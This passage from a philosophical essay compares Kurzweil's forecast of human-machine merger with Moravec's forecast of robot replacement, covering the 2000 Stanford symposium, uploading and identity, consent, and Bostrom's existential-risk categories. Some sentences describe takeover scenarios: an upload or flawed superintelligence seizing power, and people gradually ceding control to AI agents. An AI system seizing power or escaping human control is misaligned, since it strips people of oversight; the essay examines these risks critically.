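Hofstadter said more bluntly in a later interview that if Kurzweil's ideas came to pass, "it certainly would spell the end of human life". Readers debated the remark under Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008). *Hofstadter on AI* quotes him as being very glad that artificial intelligence still had a very long way to go. He regarded this as a form of optimism, and thought Kurzweil's cheerful forecasts implied a deeply pessimistic view of the human mind. He seems to have meant that if engineers could reproduce the mind within a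 few decades, it would be much shallower than he believed. This supplies a reason that Joy did not give, because a copy that misses most of what is in a mind would not be the same person. But it is only a reason to expect good copies to take a long time, and does not show that a good copy would fail to be human.

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis's book *The Artilect War* is mostly about the ethical and political questions that "godlike" machines would raise. He predicted that people who stayed human would treat cyborgs, who are part human and part machine, just as they treat machines. This is plausible, because someone without implants has reason to worry about what a vastly more powerful being can do, even if that being grew up human. But the two endings would be alike only for people who refused to merge with machines. Cyborgs would still see a large difference between merging and dying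 out.

### The Stanford symposium

Hofstadter brought most of these people together on 1 April 2000 for a public symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" The title combined Kurzweil's "spiritual machines" with Moravec's robots, and its question was only about replacement. The Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* reprinted the webcast's description, which attributed the same forecast to Kurzweil and Moravec, that computers would outstrip people and usurp their place as "the highest product of evolution".

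Besides Hofstadter there were eight speakers:

| Speaker | Known for |
|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | The forecast of merger |
| Hans Moravec | The forecast of replacement |
| Bill Joy | The warning in *Wired* |
| Ralph Merkle | Nanotechnology |
| John Holland | Programs that improve by a process like natural selection |
| John Koza | Genetic programming, which evolves computer programs |
| Kevin Kelly | Editing *Wired* and writing *Out of Control* |
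| Frank Drake | Searching for signals from other civilisations |

*Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, an announcement the Foresight Institute's director sent out beforehand, warned that the event might get heated because of Joy's recent article. An attendee reported in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, written four days after the event, that an audience of 700 to 800 overflowed the hall.

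Hofstadter admitted to the audience that he had stacked the panel. Mike Linksvayer (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, pointed out that Hofstadter had invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, though some listeners thought he meant that he had left out opponents of technology. Searle, who had argued with Kurzweil in the hotel bar, was not on the panel. Hofstadter wanted to discuss how people should deal with new kinds of minds rather than debate again whether machines could be conscious. That was a reasonable way to save time, but it removed the issue that most clearly divides the two endings, since only merger depends on machines having experiences.

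Moravec told the audience that Kurzweil had said nearly everything he would have said himself. The exception was that Kurzweil expected machine intelligence to come from studying the brain, or even from downloading people, while Moravec expected it to come from robotics. Much of Moravec's own talk was about robots, from factory vehicles and vacuum cleaners to machines that could reason. He did not mention that people would end up as machines in one forecast and as pensioners in the other.

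Moravec did mention downloading in his answer to Joy, who had warned about engineered diseases. He said society would develop defences against new threats, much as living things evolved immune systems, and that people could escape disease altogether if they "just become non-biological". So he presented merger as a defence too, but against germs. He also repeated his view that competition between companies made the new technologies practically impossible to stop.

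The panel also disagreed about how fast the field would progress. Holland thought researchers understood intelligence too poorly to get far without better theory, and compared the field to fusion power, which had absorbed billions of dollars over five decades without success. Koza said that evolving a program to do something comparable to one second of brain activity took about 10¹⁵ operations, or months on ordinary computers. Kurzweil had a good answer to Koza, which was that a program has to learn a skill only once and anybody can then copy it. Holland's objection was harder to answer, because nobody could predict when the missing theory would be found.

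The other disagreement was over restraint. Joy wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research, and Merkle replied that someone with worse intentions would then do it first. Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly useful for attack or for defence. The Integrity Papers described Merkle's answer as evasive. Late in the afternoon Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all software and hardware development, and the audience laughed. About half an hour later he conceded that pursuing every kind of research at full speed would probably be naive.

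Someone who expected merger and someone who expected replacement could take the same side in both disputes, as Kurzweil and Moravec did, because neither dispute was about which ending to prefer.

### Neither ending

Kelly answered the symposium's question with a flat no. His written version, The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, goes through the title word by word and makes its main argument under "replace". He observed that the world has about two million species because a new one seldom replaces an old one. It usually fits between existing species or builds on their success, since inventing a new way of living is easier than driving out a species that already has one. Most extinctions have other causes, such as changes in climate or comet impacts.

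Kelly expected machine minds to fit in similarly. A calculator is better at arithmetic than anybody, but no one feels threatened by it, because its intelligence is so unlike ours. He thought most artificial minds would be like this, closer to "artificial aliens" than to artificial humans. Engineers would have no reason to duplicate the human mind, because people can already make new humans easily. Robots would mostly do the jobs that people did not want.

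Kelly's claim can be true even if Moravec was right that species almost never survive an encounter with a superior competitor. Kelly was counting all new species, most of which do not compete directly with an older one, while Moravec was counting only the cases in which a better competitor arrives and wants the same food and territory. Which claim applies to robots depends on whether they would compete with people for the same things. Kelly weakened his own case by guessing that technology "wants to do whatever humans do", because robots that did so would not stay in niches of their own.

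He was also less opposed to merger than his answer suggests. He thought people were far more likely to "redefine ourselves than to disappear", and he expected the coming century to be one long identity crisis over what a human is. People who redefine themselves by adopting one implant after another would reach Kurzweil's ending. But he warned that if humans morphed into robots by 2100, civilised humans would have lasted just 400 generations, the shortest life of any species. That compares the length of civilisation with the lifespans of whole species, and humans existed for hundreds of thousands of years before they built cities.

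Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, rejected both endings for a more practical reason. In both, computers become intelligent enough to design their successors, but people must first write the software that starts the process. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) wrote that people had given "absolutely no evidence of being able to write such software". He accused his colleagues of assuming that fast enough hardware would somehow solve the problem.

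Hardware was doubling in speed for a given price every year and a half or so, but software seemed to him to get slower and more bloated as it used up the extra capacity. He said a program that indexed the files on his laptop had taken about an hour ten years earlier and now took all night, even though his new laptop was far more powerful in every respect.

Lanier gave several causes. The time many tasks take grows faster than the amount of data they work on. If it grows with the square of the amount of data, for instance, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 32 times as much data in the same time. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. The capacity of his hard disk had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it, which created a bottleneck. Software is also *brittle*, by which he meant that it breaks before it bends, so a small incompatibility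 can stop a large program. Large programs are full of old code that nobody dares to remove, and programmers working to tight deadlines add more.

He was unsure whether all this came from human error or from the nature of software, and called this the most important question about the future of mankind if forecasts like Kurzweil's and Moravec's had any credibility. He suspected the problem might be built in. In every complex system he knew, the parts that changed quickly could not change very much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would take an extremely long time to evolve into owls. He therefore expected humans to stay in control, "for better or for worse", and joked that a Windows crash would probably save them from the robots.

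His alternative was not entirely reassuring. He thought that if software stayed bad, medical treatments that greatly extend life would be expensive, and the very rich might use them until they were practically a separate species. Part of the merger story would then come true for a small class, who would have changed themselves profoundly while everyone else stayed as they were.

### Kurzweil's reply to Lanier

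In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) described "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a field's future by one's own daily frustrations. He recalled that in 1985 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, so many of them scoffed at a plan to finish within fifteen years. He also invited Lanier to try doing modern work on a fifteen-year-old computer, and argued that programs respond slowly mainly because users keep demanding that they do more.

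By his figures, a speech-recognition program in 1985 cost $5,000, knew 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001 a $50 program knew 100,000 words and needed five minutes. He said his teams of three or four people could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with about one year for the price-performance of processors.

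The estimate is evidence against the charge that software does not improve, but the improvement is slow by the standards of his forecast. He expected software with human-level intelligence around 2030. If programmers' productivity doubled every six years, they would by then be about 28 times as productive as in 2001, while hardware whose value for money doubled every year would be some 500 million times better value. If people had to write an artificial mind by hand, a 28-fold gain might well not be enough.

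Kurzweil thought engineers would study the brain region by region and copy its methods. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen regions that process sound, and his software could pick out one speaker against a noisy background. Kurzweil expected detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. Many of them would use *self-organising* methods, in which a program adjusts itself in response to examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. He estimated that the genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it produces a brain with 100 trillion connections, because most of the detail comes from growth and experience. A fairly small program might therefore grow into a mind without becoming brittle.

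This was the best part of his reply because it addressed Lanier's objection directly. But it was still a plan, and hearing was one of the few abilities he could cite working models for.

### The two doubts in 2026

Lanier's doubt has not held up well. The AI systems that now write large programs also write code for AI research, so the kind of software he said nobody knew how to write is at least partly in use. He saw no sign that faster hardware could outrun the problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", but such achievements did come. Developers now train large neural networks on huge collections of text and other data, and the networks acquire abilities that no programmer wrote into them. These systems make mistakes, some of them strange, but they cope with misspellings, vague requests and missing information that would have stopped the programs Lanier complained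 about.

Kurzweil was right about self-organising methods but mostly wrong, so far, about where the designs would come from. Neural networks borrow the general idea of many simple connected units from the brain, but their developers did not design them by copying hundreds of brain regions. This weakens his reason for calling the result a merger, because he considered machine intelligence human on the grounds that engineers would derive it from human brains. Today's systems get most of their human qualities from human writing, which is closer to the cultural inheritance Moravec had in mind when he called robots children.

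Better software also removes a protection that Lanier valued. He called the unreliability of computers "the best insurance our species has", because it would make dangerous biological work slow and expensive. By his own reasoning, software good enough to make long life cheap would also make biological weapons cheap, which was Joy's greatest fear.

Lanier's view that particular people are responsible for whatever machines do has lasted better. He saw no difference between a machine acting on its own and humans giving up their responsibility. Companies decide how much freedom to give an AI agent, and they could decide otherwise. But Kaczynski's passage describes how many such decisions, each reasonable, might leave people unable to take back control. Lanier did not explain what would prevent this.

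Kelly's doubt is harder to judge, because neither Moravec nor Kurzweil expected humans to die out by 2026. Kelly was right that machine minds would be unlike ours. AI systems can prove difficult theorems but still fail at visual puzzles that people find easy. He was less accurate in expecting many kinds of specialist machines, each in its own niche. A single AI model can now write programs, translate, tutor and answer customers' questions, so it can do work in many human occupations at once. People may well invent new occupations, as The Technium predicts, but a developer can train a model for a new job in months, whereas a competitor in nature usually needs many generations to adapt to a new way of living.

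Hofstadter had been glad that artificial intelligence was far away, but he changed his mind. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* records an interview in which he expected humans to recede into the background, having "handed the baton over to our successors". He said he could see this being acceptable if it took hundreds of years, but it was happening over a few years. He found that terrifying because it suggested that everything he used to believe was being overturned.

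## Whether the difference mattered morally

Hofstadter could imagine accepting humanity's successors if the handover took centuries, so he cared how the change happened as well as who came afterwards. Merger could be morally better than replacement because people alive at the time might survive it, they might consent to it, those who decline might be treated well by the majority, and human values might continue. But neither ending guarantees any of these. People could die in a botched merger, or live long and happy lives before kind machines replaced them.

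### Survival as a pattern

Moravec and Kurzweil both relied on pattern identity, the view that a person survives wherever their pattern continues. Moravec wanted a way to leave the body behind, and he accepted that one copy of a person might then live on Earth while another lived in space. Kurzweil instead wanted something close to immortality. He wrote that "We will be software, not hardware", and that staying alive would depend on making backups often enough.

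Under pattern identity, Moravec's future also offers survival to people who stay on Earth. Moravec mentioned robot physicians "able to reconstitute live humans from fragments or digital recordings". A pensioner rebuilt from a recording would survive in the same sense as Molly, the character in Kurzweil's book who moves from a brain to software. The two futures differ more in how long this kind of survival lasts, because Moravec expected machines from space to eventually overrun the Earth.

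Copies are the main difficulty for pattern identity. Kurzweil asks Molly to suppose that the authorities promise to destroy every copy of someone's mind, but secretly keep one and start it up later. He says the person would never know, and asks whether this contradicts the idea that an upload is the same person as the original. Molly says he wouldn't understand, then admits that she is confused. Her confusion is reasonable, because if pattern identity is true, the person would know when they woke up. Anyone who finds it natural to say otherwise is already thinking of the copy as somebody else.

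The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way to accept being copied in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined surgeons dividing a person's brain and putting each half into a new body, where it keeps the person's memories and character. The two patients are different people, so they cannot both be the original, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, most of us would say that the person had survived, and it is hard to see how the survival of the other half as well could mean that the person had died. Parfit concluded that what matters is *relation R*, rather than identity. Relation R is the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person to someone later, and one person can have this relation to two successors.

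Parfit's view helps the case for merger, because an upload need not be strictly identical to the original to be worth becoming. But it also brings merger closer to replacement, because the links between an earlier and a later mind can be strong or weak, and a mind that grows a trillionfold might keep only weak links to the person it came from. Chalmers also considered rebuilding a dead person from videos, writings and other people's memories, which might preserve some links and lose others. On Parfit's view, a complete upload, such a reconstruction and a robot that inherits only human culture might differ mostly in degree.

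### The view that uploading is death

On the biological view, a person is a living brain or organism and lasts only as long as it does. Even a perfect upload made by destroying the brain would therefore be a twin who starts life when the original dies.

Chalmers made the best argument for this pessimism in a thought experiment about a man called Dave. Scanners upload Dave without harming him, so there are two conscious beings, the original BioDave and the uploaded DigiDave. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

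He then argued for the opposite conclusion. Each month for 100 months, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. Replacing 1 percent of a brain does not seem to kill anyone. If Dave survives each step, he survives the whole process and ends up with an entirely silicon brain. A critic could say that Dave dies gradually, but would then have to explain why the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain does not kill people too.

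Chalmers was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he said he would hesitate to undergo a form that destroyed his brain all at once. He also reported a 2009 survey in which 931 philosophers considered a *teletransporter*, a machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of these, 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death. In a 2020 survey question about uploading itself, about 54 percent chose death and 27 percent survival.

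Clas Weber defended the distinction between gradual and sudden uploading in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, a paper for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Keith Wiley and Randal Koene had argued that speed cannot matter. Replacing a brain at 1,000 neurons a second takes about 1,000 days, and they reasoned that the rate could be raised little by little without reaching a speed at which the patient suddenly dies. Weber replied that speed is a sign of a deeper difference in causation. In his view, an object lasts by causing its own later states. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and someone reassembled the same matter in the same shape, the result would be a replica, because the original statue did not cause the new one in the right way. Gradual replacement keeps much more of this causal link than copying does.

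Chalmers had already questioned such comparisons, because whether a rebuilt ship is the same ship may be only a question about how we use the word "same", whereas whether I survive seems to be more than that. Even so, if Weber is right, Molly may well have survived her decade of piecemeal replacement, but the backups would not make her immortal. If someone died in an accident and the authorities restored them from a file, the original person would still be dead, and a new person would have their memories.

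Mark Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argued that uploading raises no harder problems about identity than the body-changing cases philosophers already discuss. He may be right, but philosophers have not solved the problems those cases raise either.

### Whether anyone would be there

A perfect copy would be no use to anyone hoping to survive if it had no experiences. Searle made this his main objection when he reviewed Kurzweil's book for The New York Review of Books in April 1999. He granted every forecast about computing power but said that none of them mattered, because a simulation of a process is not the process. Just as a perfect simulation of a stomach would not digest a pizza, he argued, a computer could simulate the brain processes that cause consciousness without being conscious.

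Searle's argument rests on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment he had published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives Chinese symbols. A rule book tells him which symbols to pass out in response. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle held that a computer is in the same position, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules.

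In May The New York Review of Books printed an exchange between Kurzweil and Searle. Kurzweil argued that the man in Searle's Chinese Room is only one part of the system, and that the understanding lies in the whole pattern of the program and the notes he makes, just as no single neuron understands English. He also said he was proposing to recreate what the brain does, not to simulate it, and that an artificial stomach could digest a pizza. Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" can mean two things, since a pocket calculator produces the same answers as a person doing arithmetic but does not have the person's thoughts.

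Moravec (1999) estimated in a letter to the same magazine, *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of work to produce one second of intelligent conversation. No one can picture a system that large, so our feeling that nothing in the room understands may be a poor guide. But Moravec went further and said that a mind is conscious because it attributes feelings to itself. That seems to assume what he needed to show, because Searle could ask whether a machine that attributes feelings to itself has any.

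Searle's position leaves room for merger. He had no objection in principle to an artificial brain with a different chemistry, provided it had the brain's power to cause consciousness. He denied only that running the right program is enough to produce consciousness.

Chalmers used the same gradual replacement to defend machine consciousness. If Dave, the person whose neurons are being replaced, lost his experiences during the process, they would have to vanish all at once or fade. It is hard to believe that they could all vanish when one neuron is replaced. If they faded, Dave would at some point have only dim remnants of experience while sincerely insisting that nothing had changed. Some people with brain damage deny that they are blind, but they bump into furniture. Dave would not, because every part of his brain would still do its job. This makes fading seem unlikely, though it does not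 rule it out.

Recent work has not settled the matter. Tom McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argued that views like Searle's and views like Chalmers's both claim more than the scientific evidence can support, and that agnosticism is the only justifiable position. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has argued for a biological view related to Searle's. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* describes Seth's article as probably the most developed case for such an approach, and notes that he is open to the idea that machines could be conscious if they are in some sense alive.

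### Agar's wager

People offered the chance to upload would have to decide without knowing whether they would survive it. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Nicholas Agar (2011) treated the decision as a bet, which he called *Searle's Wager* after Pascal's argument for believing in God. If Kurzweil is right, people who upload gain enormous abilities, while those who refuse get only the improvements that a biological brain allows. If Searle is right, uploading kills people who would have lived on had they refused. Agar thought that even someone who gives Kurzweil an 80 percent chance of being right should refuse.

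Agar did not put values on the outcomes, but suppose an enhanced biological life is worth 1 and death 0. If uploading carries a 20 percent chance of death, it is a good bet only if an uploaded life is worth more than 1.25. If the chance is 50 percent, an uploaded life has to be worth more than 2.

Since Kurzweil promised a mind millions of times more powerful, 1.25 looks easy to reach. Agar replied that he expected medicine to give biological people very long and healthy lives before uploading became possible, so they would have a great deal to lose. He also thought the extra abilities would be worth much less to people than their size suggests, just as most people would not value $100 million a hundred times as much as $1 million. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on people having good alternatives to uploading. Agar accepted that if uploading came before the medical advances,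 it could be rational for someone with a terminal illness.

Neil Levy (2011) objected that people cannot live by a rule against doing anything that might kill them, because too many ordinary actions would break it. He also thought uploading was less likely to be fatal than Agar supposed. The philosopher John Danaher explained in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Levy was challenging the claim that the possible loss is much greater than the possible gain. Levy's first objection defeats an absolute rule, but a one-in-five chance of death is far greater than the risk of crossing a road. His second objection therefore matters more, and it raises the unsolved problem of consciousness again.

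Chalmers's preference for gradual uploading is another possible reply, but Agar doubted that going slowly would help. He compared the patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies forgotten names. If the implants did every task perfectly, the patient might never notice that their mind was shrinking. This is the fading that Chalmers found implausible, so how safe gradual uploading is depends on which of them is right.

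Agar's table of outcomes omits the case where the upload is conscious but is a different person. That outcome is the same as death for the person making the bet, but it is very different in a moral comparison of merger with replacement, because the world then contains a new conscious being.

### An example with a thousand people

Imagine a community of 1,000 people. In the merger case, 600 upload in middle age, when each has 30 years left to live, by a method that destroys the brain. The other 400 choose not to upload and live out their natural lives. In the replacement case, all 1,000 live out their natural lives in peace and leave behind 1,000 machine minds. Suppose that the machine minds are conscious if the uploads are, that neither community has any more children, and that we count after the last biological person has died. A "conscious successor" here is a conscious being that is not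 one of the original 1,000.

| | Merger: survivors | Merger: lives cut short | Merger: conscious successors | Replacement: survivors | Replacement: lives cut short | Replacement: conscious successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads are the same people | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Uploads are conscious but different people | 0 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Uploads are not conscious | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

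If uploads are the same people as the originals, 600 people survive under merger who would die of old age under replacement. This is a strong reason to prefer merger, even though the replacement case ends with more conscious beings. That surplus comes from assuming one machine for each person, but a merged community could build extra machines too.

If uploads are conscious but are different people from the originals, merger is worse than a peaceful replacement, because 600 people each lose 30 years of life, or 18,000 years in total, and there are fewer successors. If uploads are not conscious, both communities end with nobody, but the merged one has also lost those 18,000 years.

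If the doubt is about what a person is or whether computers can be conscious, either all 600 people survive uploading or none do. An 80 percent chance of survival then means an 80 percent chance that everyone survives and a 20 percent chance that everyone dies, rather than about 480 survivors and 120 deaths. If everyone had died, the community would not find out, because the uploads would behave the same way in all three rows.

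The result changes if people upload only when they are about to die. Hardly any lives are then cut short, and merger is at least as good for the original people in every row. The result also changes if the machines kill the 1,000 instead of waiting, which makes replacement much worse. Moravec's future begins with the peaceful version, but he did not expect it to stay peaceful.

### Consent

Moravec's emigrants consent more formally than anyone in Kurzweil's future, because they accept fixed terms before they leave. Molly's generation merges with machines one purchase at a time, under growing pressure to keep up. Nobody in either future asks the whole population whether machines should come to run the world.

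Consent also requires people to understand what they are agreeing to, which is especially hard with uploading. A patient considering risky surgery can ask how many earlier patients died, but asking earlier uploads would not help, because an unconscious upload would report a successful move just as a conscious one would. Agar considered testing a small implant first, such as one that does mental arithmetic. But the patient might notice no difference even if the implant merely delivered answers to the part of the brain that was still conscious.

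Chalmers predicted that once people had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains, few would seriously doubt that those friends and relatives were conscious. Molly says that her society settled the matter at least twenty years before 2099. Kurzweil answers that of course she feels that way, because she is already on the other side. The people most confident that uploading works would try it first, and those who thought it was death would stay behind in shrinking numbers, so a consensus that it works could form whether or not it was true.

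Unlike merging, peaceful replacement does not require anyone to risk their life on a theory of consciousness. Its weakness is that people may drift into it without choosing it. Mistakenly consenting to a fatal procedure seems worse for the people involved, since those who drift into replacement at least live out their lives.

### Those who decline

An unmodified human would live very differently in the two futures:

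| | Moravec's Earth, from about 2050 | Kurzweil's world in 2099 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Most people on Earth are still broadly human | Unmodified humans are hard to find |
| Income | A pension from taxes on robot companies | Kurzweil described no special provision |
| Political power | Only humans vote | Machine-based intelligences have secured basic rights; special laws protect unmodified humans |
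| Work | Nobody needs to work | Anyone doing serious work is software |
| Culture | People form "tribes" with customs of their own, and companies compete to please them | Most new art is beyond them, and scholars publish in formats they cannot read |
| Chance to change later | Improvement within human limits at home; anything more means leaving Earth | They can upload without leaving |
| Greatest danger | Manipulation by companies, and eventually machines from space | The majority may stop respecting them |

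People who decline modification are better off in Moravec's forecast of replacement than in Kurzweil's forecast of merger, at least for a few generations, until the machines in space arrive. On Moravec's Earth they have a guaranteed income, belong to the majority and live in a culture still made for people like them. In Kurzweil's 2099 they are protected as a curiosity.

Kurzweil's future is better than Moravec's for people who change their minds about merging. Someone who has lived unmodified for eighty years can still join everyone else, whereas Moravec expected late emigrants to be eaten. In his reply to Lanier, Kurzweil also argued that these technologies would soon be almost free because prices fall so fast. That would help people who want to merge but cannot afford it, though not people who refuse on principle.

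Agar doubted that uploads and unmodified humans could keep any agreement for long. James Hughes, a transhumanist, thought a democracy could protect everyone as long as it treated both enhanced and unenhanced people as persons. Agar thought this might work while the gap between them was moderate and fairly constant, but uploads would grow more powerful at an increasing rate while unmodified humans stayed much as they were. The same objection applies to Moravec's voters, who must control machines that keep improving. Moravec's answer was to build the law into the companies' motives, while Molly cites both the law and her kind's reverence for its human origins. Both answers depend on the stronger side keeping those attitudes as it grows and changes.

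### Whether human values would continue

Kurzweil imagined a good deal of continuity. Molly still cares about her children, friendship and privacy, and says she lives for moments of serenity and real feeling. Her experiences, she explains, have an old human foundation, though many of the newer ones are hard to trace back to it. She has also kept her old personality because it has "a lot of sentimental value" to her, but she now has several others, and her favourites are a few that George invented.

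Agar thought enhancement might remove people's desire to protect the things they now love, even as it increased their power to do so. He suggested that most parents would be as disturbed to learn they would stop caring about their children as to learn they would be unable to protect them. This is a serious worry about merging, because a person may consent to it for the sake of values that the change then destroys. But it does not apply to every enhancement, since people already become better educated without ceasing to love their families.

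Separately built machines could also carry human values forward, as Moravec hoped. A careful engineer might give a machine kinder values than most people have, while a selfish person who uploads would still be selfish, so neither ending reliably leads to better values. Merger starts with a mind that already has human values, but enough redesign could remove that advantage.

### The impersonal view and attachment to humankind

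Some people hold the impersonal view that only the quality of the later lives matters, not who lives them. On this view, a future full of happy, curious and affectionate machines is good whether or not any of them used to be human. Moravec spoke in this spirit when he called the robots a "worthy successor". So did Kurzweil when, in his reply to Lanier, he described evolution as a movement towards greater intelligence, creativity, beauty and love, and therefore "a spiritual direction". If that is what makes the future good, Kurzweil did not need to insist that its inhabitants were once people.

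One merit of the impersonal view is that it does not dismiss a mind because of what it is made of. In the thousand-person example, it favours replacement whenever machines are conscious and all the lives are equally good, because 1,000 good lives are better than 600. But it would also justify killing the original 1,000 if that made room for enough happier machines. Most people drawn to the view would want to add a rule against killing. With that rule, it matters again whether people survive and consent, though replacing people only after they died naturally would still be acceptable.

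The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to this way of thinking in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who know much more than people do and want to take over human affairs. He thought humans could reasonably side with humans in such a case, without needing to claim that humans matter more to the universe. People are similarly loyal to their families without believing that their children are the best in existence.

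Someone who takes an impersonal moral view can answer that loyalty to one's own kind has excused much cruelty to outsiders. This history is a good reason not to mistreat conscious machines. But a parent who would never harm someone else's child may still refuse to give that child the family home, and people can likewise treat machines well without being obliged to hand the world over to them.

Attachment to particular people usually favours merger over replacement, since a friend who has uploaded might still be a friend, while a new machine would be a stranger. But this holds only if the upload is the same person and still cares. Someone attached to human life itself, with its bodies, childhoods and generations, would lose what they love in both Kurzweil's 2099 and the distant future Moravec described.

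### Bostrom's list of disasters

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) was one of the first systematic lists of existential risks, which he defined as those that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He divided them into four groups. *Bangs* are sudden disasters that cause extinction. In *crunches*, humanity survives but never develops into something greater. In *shrieks*, some form of posthuman life arises, but it is only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In *whimpers*, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value.

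One of Bostrom's shrieks was "take-over by a transcending upload". A single uploaded person might improve their own mind, use the improved mind to make further improvements, and quickly become far more powerful than everyone else. A selfish upload could then prevent others from uploading and shape the world to suit itself. Even if the upload was conscious and was the same person as before, so that a human being had survived as a machine, this would be a catastrophe for almost everybody else.

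He also classed as a shriek the rise to power of a flawed artificial superintelligence that pursues poor goals. He classed as a whimper the gradual loss of human values through evolutionary competition, which could happen to both uploads and separately built machines. His categories did not separate merger from replacement because he sorted outcomes by how much of a good future was lost, and a former human could cause as great a loss as a separately built machine.

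Bostrom's definition of existential risk refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, so the end of the human species is not automatically a disaster. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* raises a "Problem of Good Extinction" against definitions that equate existential risk with human extinction. If humans gradually developed into a better species, *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, and these definitions would count that as a catastrophe even though many people would welcome it. The article also raises the opposite problem for another definition, using the example of a conscious mind uploaded to a supercomputer. On Bostrom's definition, peaceful replacement by flourishing machines might not count as a catastrophe, while a world where everyone permanently declined to change could count as a crunch. People who feel attached to humankind would probably consider the replacement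 worse.

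## Whether talk of merging hid the prospect of replacement

Many people would mind being replaced more than they would mind merging, so a forecaster's choice of word matters. The charge against the language of merger is that it led readers to accept an outcome they would have rejected if forecasters had called it replacement. The charge holds only if the outcome really is replacement, at least in large part, and readers accepted it because of the wording. They might instead have accepted it because they liked it or thought nobody could stop it.

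Authors *soften* an outcome when they make it sound acceptable, as a doctor does by telling a family that someone has "passed away". The family still knows that the person is dead. Authors *obscure* an outcome when readers of the passage do not see what will happen. Obscuring is worse, because readers cannot object to something they have not noticed. Authors can do either without meaning to deceive, and Kurzweil seems to have sincerely believed that the beings of 2099 would be human.

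### The prediction Kurzweil took back

Near the start of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that before the end of the twenty-first century, humans would no longer be the most intelligent or capable beings on the planet. He then wrote, "Actually, let me take that back," and explained that the truth of the prediction depended on how we define "human". He put both the prediction and the retraction in the table of contents, where bookshop browsers would see them.

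The retraction does not change what the forecast predicts for 2099, which is the same beings with the same powers. Humans fall behind if "human" means only biological people, and stay ahead if the word also covers machines with designs taken from human brains. A reader who was afraid of being overtaken has learned only that, under the broader definition, this would not count as humans being overtaken.

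Kurzweil could fairly reply that the definition of "human" was a real issue. He called it the main political and philosophical issue of the coming century, and Molly's census commission spends years on it. But his phrase "software-based humans" already assumes the broad definition, since it covers George as well as Molly.

The retraction softens the prediction without hiding it, because Kurzweil is blunt in the rest of the prologue. He wrote that once a computer reaches human-level intelligence, it will "necessarily roar past it". He also warned that machine intelligence would "sneak up on us", and gave an example in which a person competes with a machine and loses, rather than merging with it. Garry Kasparov was confident in 1990 that no computer would come close to beating him at chess, but programs improved by 45 rating points a year, and one beat him in 1997.

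### Who "we" are

In November 1998 Kurzweil told *Forbes* that machine-based copies of people would be much smarter than humans and "will have all the political power" (Lyons 1998, *Immortality at last*). Lyons asked whether this was good news. Kurzweil said that some readers had come away depressed, thinking that human beings and civilisation were ending, but that "Actually we will continue, but in a much more profound way." Within two answers, he had gone from calling the beings with the power "these entities" to calling them "we".

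"We" might mean the people alive in 1998, the human species, or a civilisation together with everything it makes. Readers who hear "we will continue" are likely to think of themselves and their children. Kurzweil had some justification for using it in that sense, since he expected people like Molly to live on. But he went on to tell Lyons that the change was "not an alien invasion", because it was "emerging from within our civilization". That describes who made the machines, and it would remain true if all the makers died. Moravec's robots also come from within human civilisation, and he expected them to displace people.

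Kurzweil used "our" in a similar way in "The Web Within Us", where he wrote that "our biological intelligence" was practically at a standstill while "our nonbiological intelligence" was growing faster and faster. His evidence was the history of computing, starting with the calculating machines used in the 1890 US census. People owned those machines as they might own a car, and nobody thought they were part of a clerk's mind. At the end of the same paragraph, Kurzweil compared nonbiological thinking with that of "its human progenitors", which makes the machines our offspring. The outcome is a merger only if the machines are part of us, not if they are our possessions or our offspring.

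Moravec kept merging and replacement apart more carefully. He told Platt that people could catch up with technology by changing themselves, and that "we can also build new children", by which he meant robots. The "also" shows that these are separate projects. Calling robots children still suggests a closeness that a reader might dispute, but nobody would conclude from it that the reader and the robot are the same person.

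Kurzweil spoke of a machine copy of himself as if it were someone else. When Lyons asked whether he would have himself copied, he said he probably would, but might end up jealous of the new Ray, who would share his longings and be in "a far better position than old Ray to fulfill them". Anyone who noticed this answer had good reason to doubt that "we will continue" included them.

### Medical implants as the first step

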